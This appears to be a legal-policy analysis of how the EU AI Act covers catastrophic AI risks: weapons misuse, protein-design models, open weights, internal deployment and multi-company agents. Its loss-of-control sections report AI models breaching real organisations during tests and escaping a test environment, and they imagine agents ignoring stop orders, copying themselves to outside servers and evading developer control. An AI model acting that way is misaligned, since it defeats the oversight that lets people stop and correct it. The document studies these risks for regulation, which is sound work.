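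The reply is convincing about methods but much less so about how much danger is acceptable, because that isn't mainly a technical question. A virologist at an AI company can judge better than an official whether Heron could help someone grow a virus, but has no special authority to decide how great a risk of an epidemic Europeans should accept in return for a better chatbot. If an official set a numerical limit on that risk, nobody could measure whether Heron complied. The official could, however, forbid every company to release a model with a defined capability, such as the one in tier 3, and testers could check for that capability, if imperfectly.

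Martino Lena's own proposal is more modest. The AI Office would publish a list of the points at which providers make such judgements, and each provider would have to state what it had decided at each and why. The office could then compare providers and question the ones that stand out. This would be inexpensive and useful, and it wouldn't require the office to know more than the providers do. But a provider could still explain carefully that it had accepted a high risk and then release the model.

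## Misuse for weapons: which models the rules reach

Chapter V is easiest to apply to a company that sells access to a frontier language model. It is harder to apply to a model that designs proteins but can't hold a conversation, or to a language model that anyone can download.

### A language model behind an interface

Suppose Heron's developer keeps the model on its own servers, and customers use it through a chatbot or an *API*, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Both count as placing Heron on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. This holds even if the developer has its headquarters outside the Union, or charges nothing but still acts commercially. Heron is also above the compute threshold, and weapons are among the risks that every signatory of the Code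 must assess, so the duties clearly apply.

The AI Office can also enforce these rules, because every request goes through the company's servers. The company can filter answers, keep records, suspend accounts and limit sensitive help to vetted laboratories. If someone finds a way around the filters, the company may be able to close it for everyone within a day. CSET notes that the Code calls for this kind of monitoring and repair to continue after release. If the Commission ordered the company to withdraw Heron, the company could switch it off within minutes, whereas a toymaker has to recover its cars from people's homes.

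The company's control isn't complete. Some customers may run Heron on their own computers, an arrangement Freshfields also lists as a form of placing on the market. When other companies build apps on Heron, its developer sees the requests but may not know who typed them. A patient group could also spread its questions over several providers' models so that no provider sees enough to become suspicious. None of Article 55's four duties expressly requires providers to warn each other.

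These are weaknesses in the safeguards, and the AI Office can press the company to fix them. It has no such power over a model that Chapter V doesn't cover.

### ESM3 and the meaning of "general-purpose"

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024. It works much like a language model, but its tokens represent proteins instead of words. A user describes part of a protein and ESM3 fills in the rest. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* mentions uses in medicine, biological research and clean energy. But such a tool might also help someone who wants a biological weapon.

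*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the AI Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. It argues that providers of models like ESM3 should have to assess and reduce the risk of their misuse for weapons.

Their analysis begins with Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks, and is suitable for use in many other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition. It can do many things with proteins but nothing outside biology, so whether it meets the other two depends on what "generality" means, which the Act never defines.

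The recitals support both readings. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and have learned from a large amount of data without human labelling. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical example.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), ESM3 probably falls outside the rules. The Commission's test is whether training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Protein sequences presumably don't count as language in this sense. One of the Commission's examples of a model outside the rules simulates physical systems, and Qureshi and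 colleagues consider that example close to ESM3.

The guidelines aren't binding, and they allow a model that fails the test to count as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks. Qureshi and colleagues give this exception too little weight. They argue that if the Commission excludes a music model that can produce sung lyrics, a model without any human language plainly can't qualify. But the Commission excludes the music model only if it is limited to a narrow set of tasks, so the example doesn't settle the status of a model that does many tasks without language.

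If ESM3 isn't general-purpose, it can't enter the systemic-risk category, because Article 51 allows only "a general-purpose AI model" to do so. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, also applies only to "a general-purpose AI model", so it can't make a specialised model general-purpose. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of what a model may take in or produce, which Qureshi and colleagues see as a sign that lawmakers were thinking of biological risks. They may be right, but the example could also refer to language models that accept biological sequences alongside text, rather than to models like ESM3.

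The rest of the Act doesn't fill the gap. Protein design isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and Article 2(6) exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. EvolutionaryScale calls ESM3 "a tool for scientists" but also plans versions for drug design, so the model might not qualify for the exemption.

Chapter V applies to models according to how general they are, instead of their intended purpose, so a provider whose model really is narrow has no duties under that chapter, however dangerous the model is.

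### The compute figure for the smallest ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than ten times the Commission's 10²³. The rule of thumb used earlier for Heron suggests that this can't be right. With the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report, it gives:

6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 7.71 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

The original paper on ESM3 confirms the mistake. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, give 1.07 × 10²⁴ as the figure for the largest version. Even 6.5 × 10²¹ is too high for the smallest, because the 771 billion tokens also belong to the largest version's training data. Hayes and colleagues list two training runs at the smallest size:

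| Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, shorter run | About 80 billion | 6.72 × 10²⁰ | No |
| 1.4 billion, longer run | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | No |
| 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | No |
| 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

EvolutionaryScale lets people download only the 1.4-billion-parameter version of its model. Users can access the two larger versions only through the company's interface, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the downloadable version because it is the easiest for an attacker to copy and run.

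With the correct figure, the downloadable version fails both parts of the Commission's test, falling short of the compute threshold by a factor of at least 37. This strengthens the paper's conclusion that the Act doesn't cover it, but weakens one of the proposed solutions, which is to remove the language requirement. The test would then cover the largest ESM3, which already has access controls, but still miss the version that anyone can store on a laptop.

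The correction also makes it harder to put the downloadable version in the systemic-risk category. To designate it, the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hayes and colleagues found that the larger versions were better at the hardest design tasks, so the downloadable version isn't even the most capable ESM3, although Qureshi and colleagues say that all three sizes have the same core functions.

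### Should the Act cover ESM3?

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing law.
- It could revise its guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by accepting generality within a specialised field.
- The Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
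- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. But designation depends on generous readings of both "general-purpose" and "equivalent capabilities", which EvolutionaryScale could challenge in court. An amendment would take longer, but it is the only change to the Act that removes the actual obstacle.

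Bringing ESM3 into Chapter V would also have odd results. If EvolutionaryScale signed the Code, it would have to assess whether a protein model might manipulate large populations or escape human control. A test of generality within one field might also cover other protein models, some of them from university laboratories without compliance lawyers. The Commission wanted to avoid a similar burden on small developers of language models, and raised its compute figure from the draft's 10²² partly because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit groups.

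Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much danger such tools add. Peppin and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Qureshi and colleagues discuss, think that current biological tools are very capable but unlikely to raise the chance of a real attack by much, and that there are few reliable ways to assess the risk. As Qureshi and colleagues present their view, a tool contributes meaningfully only if it is decisive by itself.

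Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can matter by making several steps easier. They divide an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could plausibly help with four. An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a group has an even chance of completing each step and the steps are independent. If a tool raises the chance to three-quarters for four of them, the overall chances are:

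- without the tool: (1/2)⁷ = 1 in 128
- with the tool: (1/2)³ × (3/4)⁴ ≈ 1 in 25

The tool makes success five times as likely, although it doesn't make any step certain. But suppose the group has no suitable laboratory, so one of the steps the tool can't help with has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The tool then raises the overall chance from 1 in 640,000 to about 1 in 126,000, which is still a fivefold increase but leaves the chance tiny. So the tool might be dangerous in the hands of a few skilled groups and make almost no difference for everyone else.

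Nobody has measured how much ESM3 helps with any of the steps. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that their model simplifies practical barriers such as getting materials. This uncertainty is a good reason to make providers investigate the danger, but not enough to justify restricting ESM3 now. EvolutionaryScale says it evaluates risks before releasing a model, and the paper by Hayes and colleagues has an appendix on precautions for the downloadable version. A legal duty to investigate would let a regulator check that work and also apply to less careful companies.

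### Models that anyone can download

A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers. At two bytes each, Heron's parameters take up 600 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

Chapter V would fully apply to Heron if its developer published the weights, because uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission, the Act exempts providers of open-source models from having to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. But the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so Heron's developer would have the same duties as if it had kept the model on its own servers.

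The Commission could order the developer to withdraw or recall Heron, and the developer could delete the files from the repository, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. The developer wouldn't know who had them and couldn't monitor their use or repair their filters. Users could also remove the safeguards. Recital 110 lists that possibility and the way a provider releases its model among the factors that influence systemic risk.

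Someone who removes Heron's safeguards is unlikely to have any duties under Chapter V. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone would need to stop it refusing requests. The guidelines also allow an open-source licence to prohibit dangerous uses, but that won't deter people planning mass murder.

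Since recall won't work, the checks before release have to be stricter than for a model behind an interface. Testers should examine the model an attacker would have, with its filters removed and any further training the attacker could afford. The Code already comes close to this, since it says testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer also needs a larger safety margin, because an attacker can keep a copy for years and combine it with better tools and more computing power as they become available.

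Timing also matters more for open weights. Under the Code, the full Model Report can sometimes arrive 15 business days after release. That delay is tolerable for a model the company can switch off, but with open weights the AI Office would receive the report after a release that nobody could reverse. The report and any outside evaluation should therefore be complete before the developer uploads the weights.

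Heron's developer would probably conclude that it can't publish the weights. Its own rules for tier 2 require filters and vetted access, and it couldn't guarantee either once people had the weights. Only a tier 1 model could have open weights under those rules. Although Chapter V doesn't require it, a more cautious developer of a tier 1 model might offer the model through an interface for six months, see what users get it to do, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

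Supporters of open weights can reply that publication lets independent researchers find dangers the developer missed and keeps smaller companies from depending on a few suppliers. Both benefits are real, and releasing most open models carries little risk because those models can't help anyone build a weapon. Supporters also argue that a new open model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. That is true, but it can't justify releasing the first model with a given capability.

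### Military and national-security uses

Under Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries and armies. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

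Under the EU treaties, lawmakers couldn't simply have extended an internal-market law to armies. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the treaty's chapter on the common security and defence policy. It also calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI.

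The exclusion doesn't exempt Heron's provider if a private group uses Heron to make a weapon, because the group isn't acting for national security and Heron is on sale for ordinary uses. If an army also buys access, the provider still has its duties for the civilian market. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so Chapter V still applies to Heron's provider if a ministry builds a military system on Heron. The position is less clear for a contractor that trains a frontier model solely for an army. The exclusion doesn't mention such a model, but the contractor may never place it on the market, and a court might consider the whole activity outside EU law.

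Some lawyers think the exclusion goes too far. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says it contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's highest court held that EU privacy rules still applied when governments made telecoms companies pass data to security services. The post adds that *national* security is hard to separate from *public* security, which the Act covers. If the police and an intelligence service use the same system to look for a terrorist group, it may be unclear whether the Act applies.

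The exclusion leaves out some of the potential users most capable of causing a catastrophe. A state weapons programme has more money, scientists and laboratories than the group whose virus wouldn't grow. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop biological weapons, with or without AI. But it has never had inspectors of its own, and it doesn't require anyone to test AI models.

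Export controls cover part of what the AI Act leaves out. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires exporters to get a permit before they send listed *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses, out of the Union. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the list includes some biotechnology but no biological AI software or model weights. They suggest adding biological models but acknowledge that this wouldn't stop misuse inside the Union.

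EU export control law might not do much about open models either, because its control list generally exempts software that is already in the public domain. An authority can also require a permit for an unlisted item if it tells the exporter that the item may be for use in a biological or chemical weapon. That works when a company has a suspicious customer, but a developer that publishes a model's weights online often doesn't know who will download them.

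## Loss of control: use before release and agents after it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. One of the models was already on the market. But according to the OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the model with the "broadest confirmed role" was a research model that OpenAI used only in-house.

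Anthropic similarly announced on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a test, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they are the real events closest to the story of the agent in the power grid. They also happened during testing, which product-safety law mostly does not cover.

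*Internal deployment* means using a model or system only inside the company that developed it. This may last a few months or for the model's whole life. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available in-house for six months before releasing it. The chapter also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. The most capable model in the world is therefore probably not publicly available.

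Andrš argues that the AI Act may cover such models, and that companies can't assume otherwise. Pistillo also leans towards coverage but calls it an open question. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of his analysis. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and had already published a report on the dangers of internal deployment, so it isn't neutral, but the chapter presents the arguments on both sides fairly.

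### How an unsold model could be "on the market"

Article 2(1)(a) of the Act covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market. The Act can therefore apply to a company that builds a *system* purely for its own use, but apparently not to one that does the same with a *model*.

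Pistillo's main argument gets round this by going through the system:

1. A model can do little by itself. To use it, a company connects it to other software and often to tools such as a code editor. The result is an AI system.
2. The Act's definition of an AI system makes no distinction between systems for staff and systems for customers.
3. A company that gives such a system to its staff in the Union is supplying it for its own use there, and so puts it into service.
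4. Under recital 97, a model that a provider has built into its own system "should be considered to be placed on the market" once that system is in service.
5. The provider therefore has the duties of Chapter V for that model.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Step 3 depends on what "in the Union" means, and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody knows how courts will read it. His example is a company with staff in EU offices. If that is enough, the Act might cover a Californian company's model only because an engineer in Dublin can access it.

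Other parts of Article 2 cover systems that run elsewhere if the user is in the Union or people use the output there. But these parts cover only systems, not models, and most of the Act's duties for systems apply to high-risk ones. A coding agent for a company's own researchers isn't on the high-risk list, so covering the system achieves little unless the model is covered too.

Step 4 is weaker because it relies on recital 97, and recitals can't create duties. A court could still use it to interpret "placing on the market". The recital also exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for supplying a product or service to others, and people's rights aren't affected. This exemption would be pointless if models used in-house were never covered. A model that drafts the canteen menu would be exempt, but one that checks a chatbot's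 answers before customers see them probably wouldn't be.

Pistillo also considers the more direct argument that using a model in one's own business already counts as placing it on the market. The Act's definition includes supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and an EU regulation on deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo finds this reading less persuasive because it leaves hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

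Article 55 is sometimes cited too, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if their duties began on the day of sale. Pistillo warns against confusing the duties Article 55 gives providers of covered models with the question of which models are covered, which Article 2 determines. So Article 55 is good evidence that Heron's developer has duties before releasing Heron, but weak evidence that it has any for a model it will never release.

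### The exemptions for research and testing

The argument against coverage starts with the wording. Lawmakers wrote "putting into service" next to AI systems but left it out for models, and a court may well assume they did so deliberately. The definition of general-purpose models in Article 3(63) also excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Because this exclusion is in an article, it carries more legal weight than recital 97.

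Pistillo replies that lawmakers may have seen no need to mention putting models into service, because a model in use is nearly always part of a system. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones. That would be perverse, but the Act already leaves out a protein-design model because it is too specialised, and may stop covering a dangerous model once others overtake it. A perverse result is therefore not strong evidence of what lawmakers intended.

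Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and such research is exempt only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market.

The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production, for example in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Researchers who train a small model to misbehave to study the misbehaviour in the laboratory are doing science, while a company that uses AI to get more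 performance from its chips is developing products.

The comparison with chemicals is limited, because work on an enormous scale can still be science, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator with a research community of thousands. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company's lawyers would surely prefer that comparison.

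They might also try to rely on the word "or" in Article 2(6), which exempts "AI systems or AI models" made for science. Pistillo notes that a company could build a research-only system around a general-purpose model, then claim that the system is exempt even though the model wasn't made for research.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on a model, not work the model does. On his reading, training Heron is exempt, but Heron is in service once the company's programmers rely on it. In practice, there may be no clear line between training and service. Anthropic has written that it deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for internal use and evaluation while the model was still in the late stages of training.

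Article 2(8) seems to exempt a hacking test before release, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's test had real effects on Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that the Act defines real-world testing as something a provider sets out to do to gather data, and that it never set out to test its models on Hugging Face. A court could reasonably decide either way.

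None of this relieved OpenAI of its Article 55 duties for the model it had already released. That model was on the market, so the duties applied during the test as well.

### A model that only builds its successor

Suppose that Heron's developer trains a more capable model, Osprey, and never sells it. The company uses Osprey only to write code, plan experiments and run the training for its next product. Andrš singles out this kind of use, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves, as a reason the legal question matters.

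It is also the most worrying case for loss of control. Osprey works with the company's code and computers every day, and a fault in Osprey could end up in its successor. Pistillo cites fears that such a process could move so fast that people no longer understand or control the result.

To decide whether Osprey falls under Chapter V, a court would have to answer five questions:

| Question | Argument for coverage | Argument against |
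|---|---|---|
| Is Osprey a general-purpose model in the legal sense? | The exclusion is for models on their way to the market, and Osprey isn't on its way there | The company uses Osprey for research and development and nothing else |
| Is Osprey in service in the Union? | Engineers in Dublin use it | All its users and servers are in California |
| Is it essential for a product? | The successor is the product | People could have built the successor without Osprey, only more slowly |
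| Is the work product-oriented? | The company wants to sell the result | Technological development is also scientific research |
| Has testing given way to use? | Staff depend on Osprey every day | Osprey is still an experiment |

The arguments for coverage are stronger on the last three questions. The first question is very uncertain, because the literal wording favours the company. The company can largely decide the second itself by not giving Osprey to anyone in the Union.

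The company needs to win on only one question, whereas the Commission needs to win on nearly all of them. If the Commission had a 70% chance on each, and the answers were independent, its chance of winning on all five would be:

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

The real chance is probably higher, since a judge who wants the Act to cover dangerous models will tend to favour coverage on every question. The Commission could also lose on the third question and still win, because the exemption in recital 97 doesn't apply if the model's use affects people's rights. That would help the Commission if Osprey broke into a hospital's patient records, but only after the harm had happened.

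The Code of Practice treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to look for it in the models that the Act covers. But Osprey, which does the research, might not be one of those models. When the successor goes on sale, the company's Model Report must describe how it intends to develop the successor further over the next six months, including with other AI models. The AI Office might first hear of Osprey then, after Osprey has done the research.

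The Commission told Soares that providers have duties for an advanced model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That is clear enough for a model like Heron, which the company always meant to sell, but it doesn't settle whether a company has duties for a model it never sells. A company that hasn't yet decided whether to sell a model could also claim that it doesn't know whether the duties apply.

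Even if the Act covers Osprey, the AI Office's strongest powers are poorly suited to it. Ordering a company to take a model off the market achieves nothing if the model isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would be much more useful against Osprey than a recall.

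### Was the break-in reportable?

The Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents under Article 55 and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

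The definition of a serious incident, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

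A break-in at a technology company doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody died, and a website for AI models isn't critical infrastructure like a power grid. If the intruders had reached personal data, that might count as a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, and the damage to the victim's computers might count as serious harm to property. OpenAI has signed the Code, which specifically names serious cybersecurity breaches, so its commitments go further than the definition.

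Small changes to the facts could remove the duty. If only the in-house research model had taken part, the duty would depend on the same disputes about scope as in Osprey's case. If Hugging Face's defences had held, the attack wouldn't have led to any of the four harms. If an agent only copied itself to an outside server, that would be one of the most important warnings a regulator could get about loss of control, but a company that hadn't signed the Code could argue that nothing serious had happened.

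*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This is sensible for loss of control, because a regulator can learn as much from a model's failed escape as from a successful one, with far less harm. A small office could handle only a limited number of reports, so the duty should probably cover attempts to escape a test environment but not every odd result inside one.

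A law that expressly covers internal use can still miss incidents if its reporting threshold is too high. California's law expressly covers catastrophic risk from internal use, but GovAI notes that state officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the state's threshold.

### What the Commission and the lawyers have said

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the briefings as voluntary, but that does not settle whether the law required them.

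The Commission followed up with its formal requests in August and more specific questions about the incidents in November. It can ask such questions without settling the argument about scope, because both companies also have models on the market. But asking doesn't establish that the Act covered the incidents.

An earlier case gives a better indication of the Commission's legal position. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required. If that is accurate, the Commission already considers at least some escapes from tests reportable. No court appears to have ruled on this.

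Hennis (2026), by contrast, doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required OpenAI to file the report it did. He writes for a company that sells training on AI rules, so his view carries less weight than a court's or regulator's would. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, was more cautious, telling Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation.

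Brando Benifei, who led the Act's negotiations for the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. The powers he lists include restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". That covers the model OpenAI had released, but lawyers dispute whether the research model had been placed on the market.

For the time being, the companies have a great deal of discretion. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. The law also offers few other ways for the AI Office to find out:

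| Who knows about the incident | Formal channel to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| The hacked organisation | None for breaches of a model provider's duties, unless it also builds on that provider's model |
| A company that builds on the model | A complaint under Article 89 |
| An employee or contractor of the provider | An anonymous whistleblower tool |

According to Help Net Security, the public complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers, so Hugging Face, as a victim, couldn't have used it to complain that OpenAI had neglected those duties. Hugging Face could still have written to the Commission or gone to the press. For a model like Osprey, the whistleblower tool may matter most, since only insiders know what the model is doing.

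The AI Office also must rely on the company to explain what went wrong. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident, or require companies to share what they learn. It recommends both, and wants regulators to specify which records companies must keep. Without those records, nobody outside the company can tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them.

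### One agent, three companies

When a company sells an agent, there is no longer any doubt that something is on the market. The difficulty is that several companies may share control of it. The agent in the power grid might come about like this:

| | Heron's developer | A software company | The grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Trains the model | Turns the model into an agent | Puts the agent to work |
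| Role under the Act | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer, the Act's term for a professional user |
| What it controls | How Heron tends to behave | The agent's tools and stop controls | What the agent may do and who watches it |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risk, including loss of control | Human oversight and other safety requirements, if the system is high-risk | Use the system as instructed and assign competent people to oversee it, if it is high-risk |

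Many of the largest AI companies both train a model and sell their own agents based on it. Then the first two columns describe one company, which can test the whole agent, and the AI Office can supervise both the model and the agent. Problems arise when the columns describe different companies.

According to CERRE, the Act assumes a largely linear chain from model to system to deployer, and agents don't fit neatly into the categories of high-risk system or general-purpose model. Much of the risk from agents depends on how people use them.

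An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that tests show agents built on Heron ignoring an order to stop once in every 100,000 tasks. A small firm has one agent that does 20 tasks a day, so it can expect this to happen once in 5,000 days, or about 14 years. The grid operator runs 1,000 agents that do 100 tasks a day each:

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tasks a day

The operator can expect one agent a day to ignore an order. Both customers use the same model with the same test results, but Heron's developer can't estimate the risk from the operator's agents without knowing how many there are and what they control.

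### Oversight and misuse of agents

The Act's human oversight rules are good for the systems they cover. The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. But answering emails, booking travel and writing software are not on the high-risk list, so the provider of an agent that does these things has no duty under these rules to include a stop button.

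The oversight rules may not cover even the agent in the power grid. AI in electricity supply is high-risk if its provider intends it as a *safety component*. A company that sells the agent as a way to cut electricity bills could argue that the agent has no safety function. If that argument fails, the rules will still not apply until December 2027.

Oversight can also be of little use in practice. If an employee has to approve every step, the agent saves little work. If the employee only reads a summary in the evening, the agent may already have done serious damage. The grid operator is best placed to decide which steps need approval, but it knows least about how Heron behaves under pressure.

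Whether a developer can stop an agent depends on who controls the servers running the model. An agent consists of a model and a program that keeps sending it requests. If the agent copies only the program to outside servers, the copies still need Heron, and Heron's developer can stop them by blocking their account. If the agent also copies Heron's parameters, the copies can run without the developer. An agent built on a model that anyone can download can run without the model's developer from the start.

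In the first of these cases, Heron's developer has the most reliable off switch, while the rules on stopping an agent apply to the company that built it and the company that uses it. A contract could require the developer to help within minutes, but Chapter V doesn't specifically require such a contract.

Responsibility for preventing misuse is split in a similar way. If the group that wants to grow a virus uses an agent to organise its laboratory work, Heron's developer sees the requests but may not know who the customer is. The agent's maker knows who pays and can see the whole job, but the Act doesn't require it to check what its customers are doing unless its product is high-risk. Many agent makers are small companies, and asking each of them to hire a virologist would be excessive. A duty to pass suspicious cases to the model's developer would cost much less.

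### When several agents cause the harm

The rules for reporting incidents with high-risk systems are also poorly suited to incidents caused by several systems interacting. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single event. They mention pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices without any explicit agreement. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

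A similar chain of events could start in the power grid. One agent cuts demand because prices are high, another treats the drop as a fault and shuts down a line, and a third shifts the load to a line that can't carry it, leaving half a city without power. Each agent may have done what its maker intended. Each maker could then conclude that its own system hadn't caused the blackout, and the regulator might receive no report of an AI incident.

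Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise that interactions between systems can cause incidents, and GovAI proposes more reliable ways to identify which agent did what. Both changes are worth making, but they would mainly help investigators after a blackout. To prevent one, somebody would have to test the agents together, and neither Chapter V nor the rules for high-risk systems clearly assigns that task to anyone.

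### "Everything in place"

The Commission doesn't think it needs new safeguards. Soares reports that when Anthropic's chief executive called in September for companies to slow frontier AI development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

A reasonable argument supports this. Thousands of companies may build agents, but only about ten train the most advanced models. If the AI Office makes those ten deal with loss of control, every agent built on their models should become safer, and small software companies avoid a heavy burden. The duty to reduce systemic risk is also broad enough to cover dangers nobody had thought of in 2024.

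The argument works best for agents that a model's own developer sells, because one company can test the whole product and switch it off. It is weaker for the grid operator's 1,000 agents, since a safer model doesn't stop the operator from giving them too much authority. For Osprey, the Commission would first have to convince a court that a model can count as being on the market even though nobody can buy it.

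## What a law made for catastrophic AI risk would contain

A legislature that started from scratch wouldn't have to argue about whether an unsold model is "on the market", because it could write that its law applies to models a company uses in-house. A *purpose-built regime* is a law designed from the start for catastrophic risks from the most capable AI. What it contains depends mainly on five choices:

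- what triggers it, such as a sale, a training run, a dangerous capability or the size of a company
- whether it covers internal use
- whether a company needs permission in advance
- how it defines a catastrophe
- who checks that companies comply

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws made for catastrophic AI risk. The EU has not, but it has regulated chemical and nuclear plants for decades without treating them as products.

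### California's definition by numbers

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

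- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition easily covers both the home-made virus and the agent in the power grid. It doesn't mention a market, so it also covers a nerve gas attack on a city far from California. Under the AI Act, the AI model's provider could argue that the attack's effect on the EU market was too small to count.

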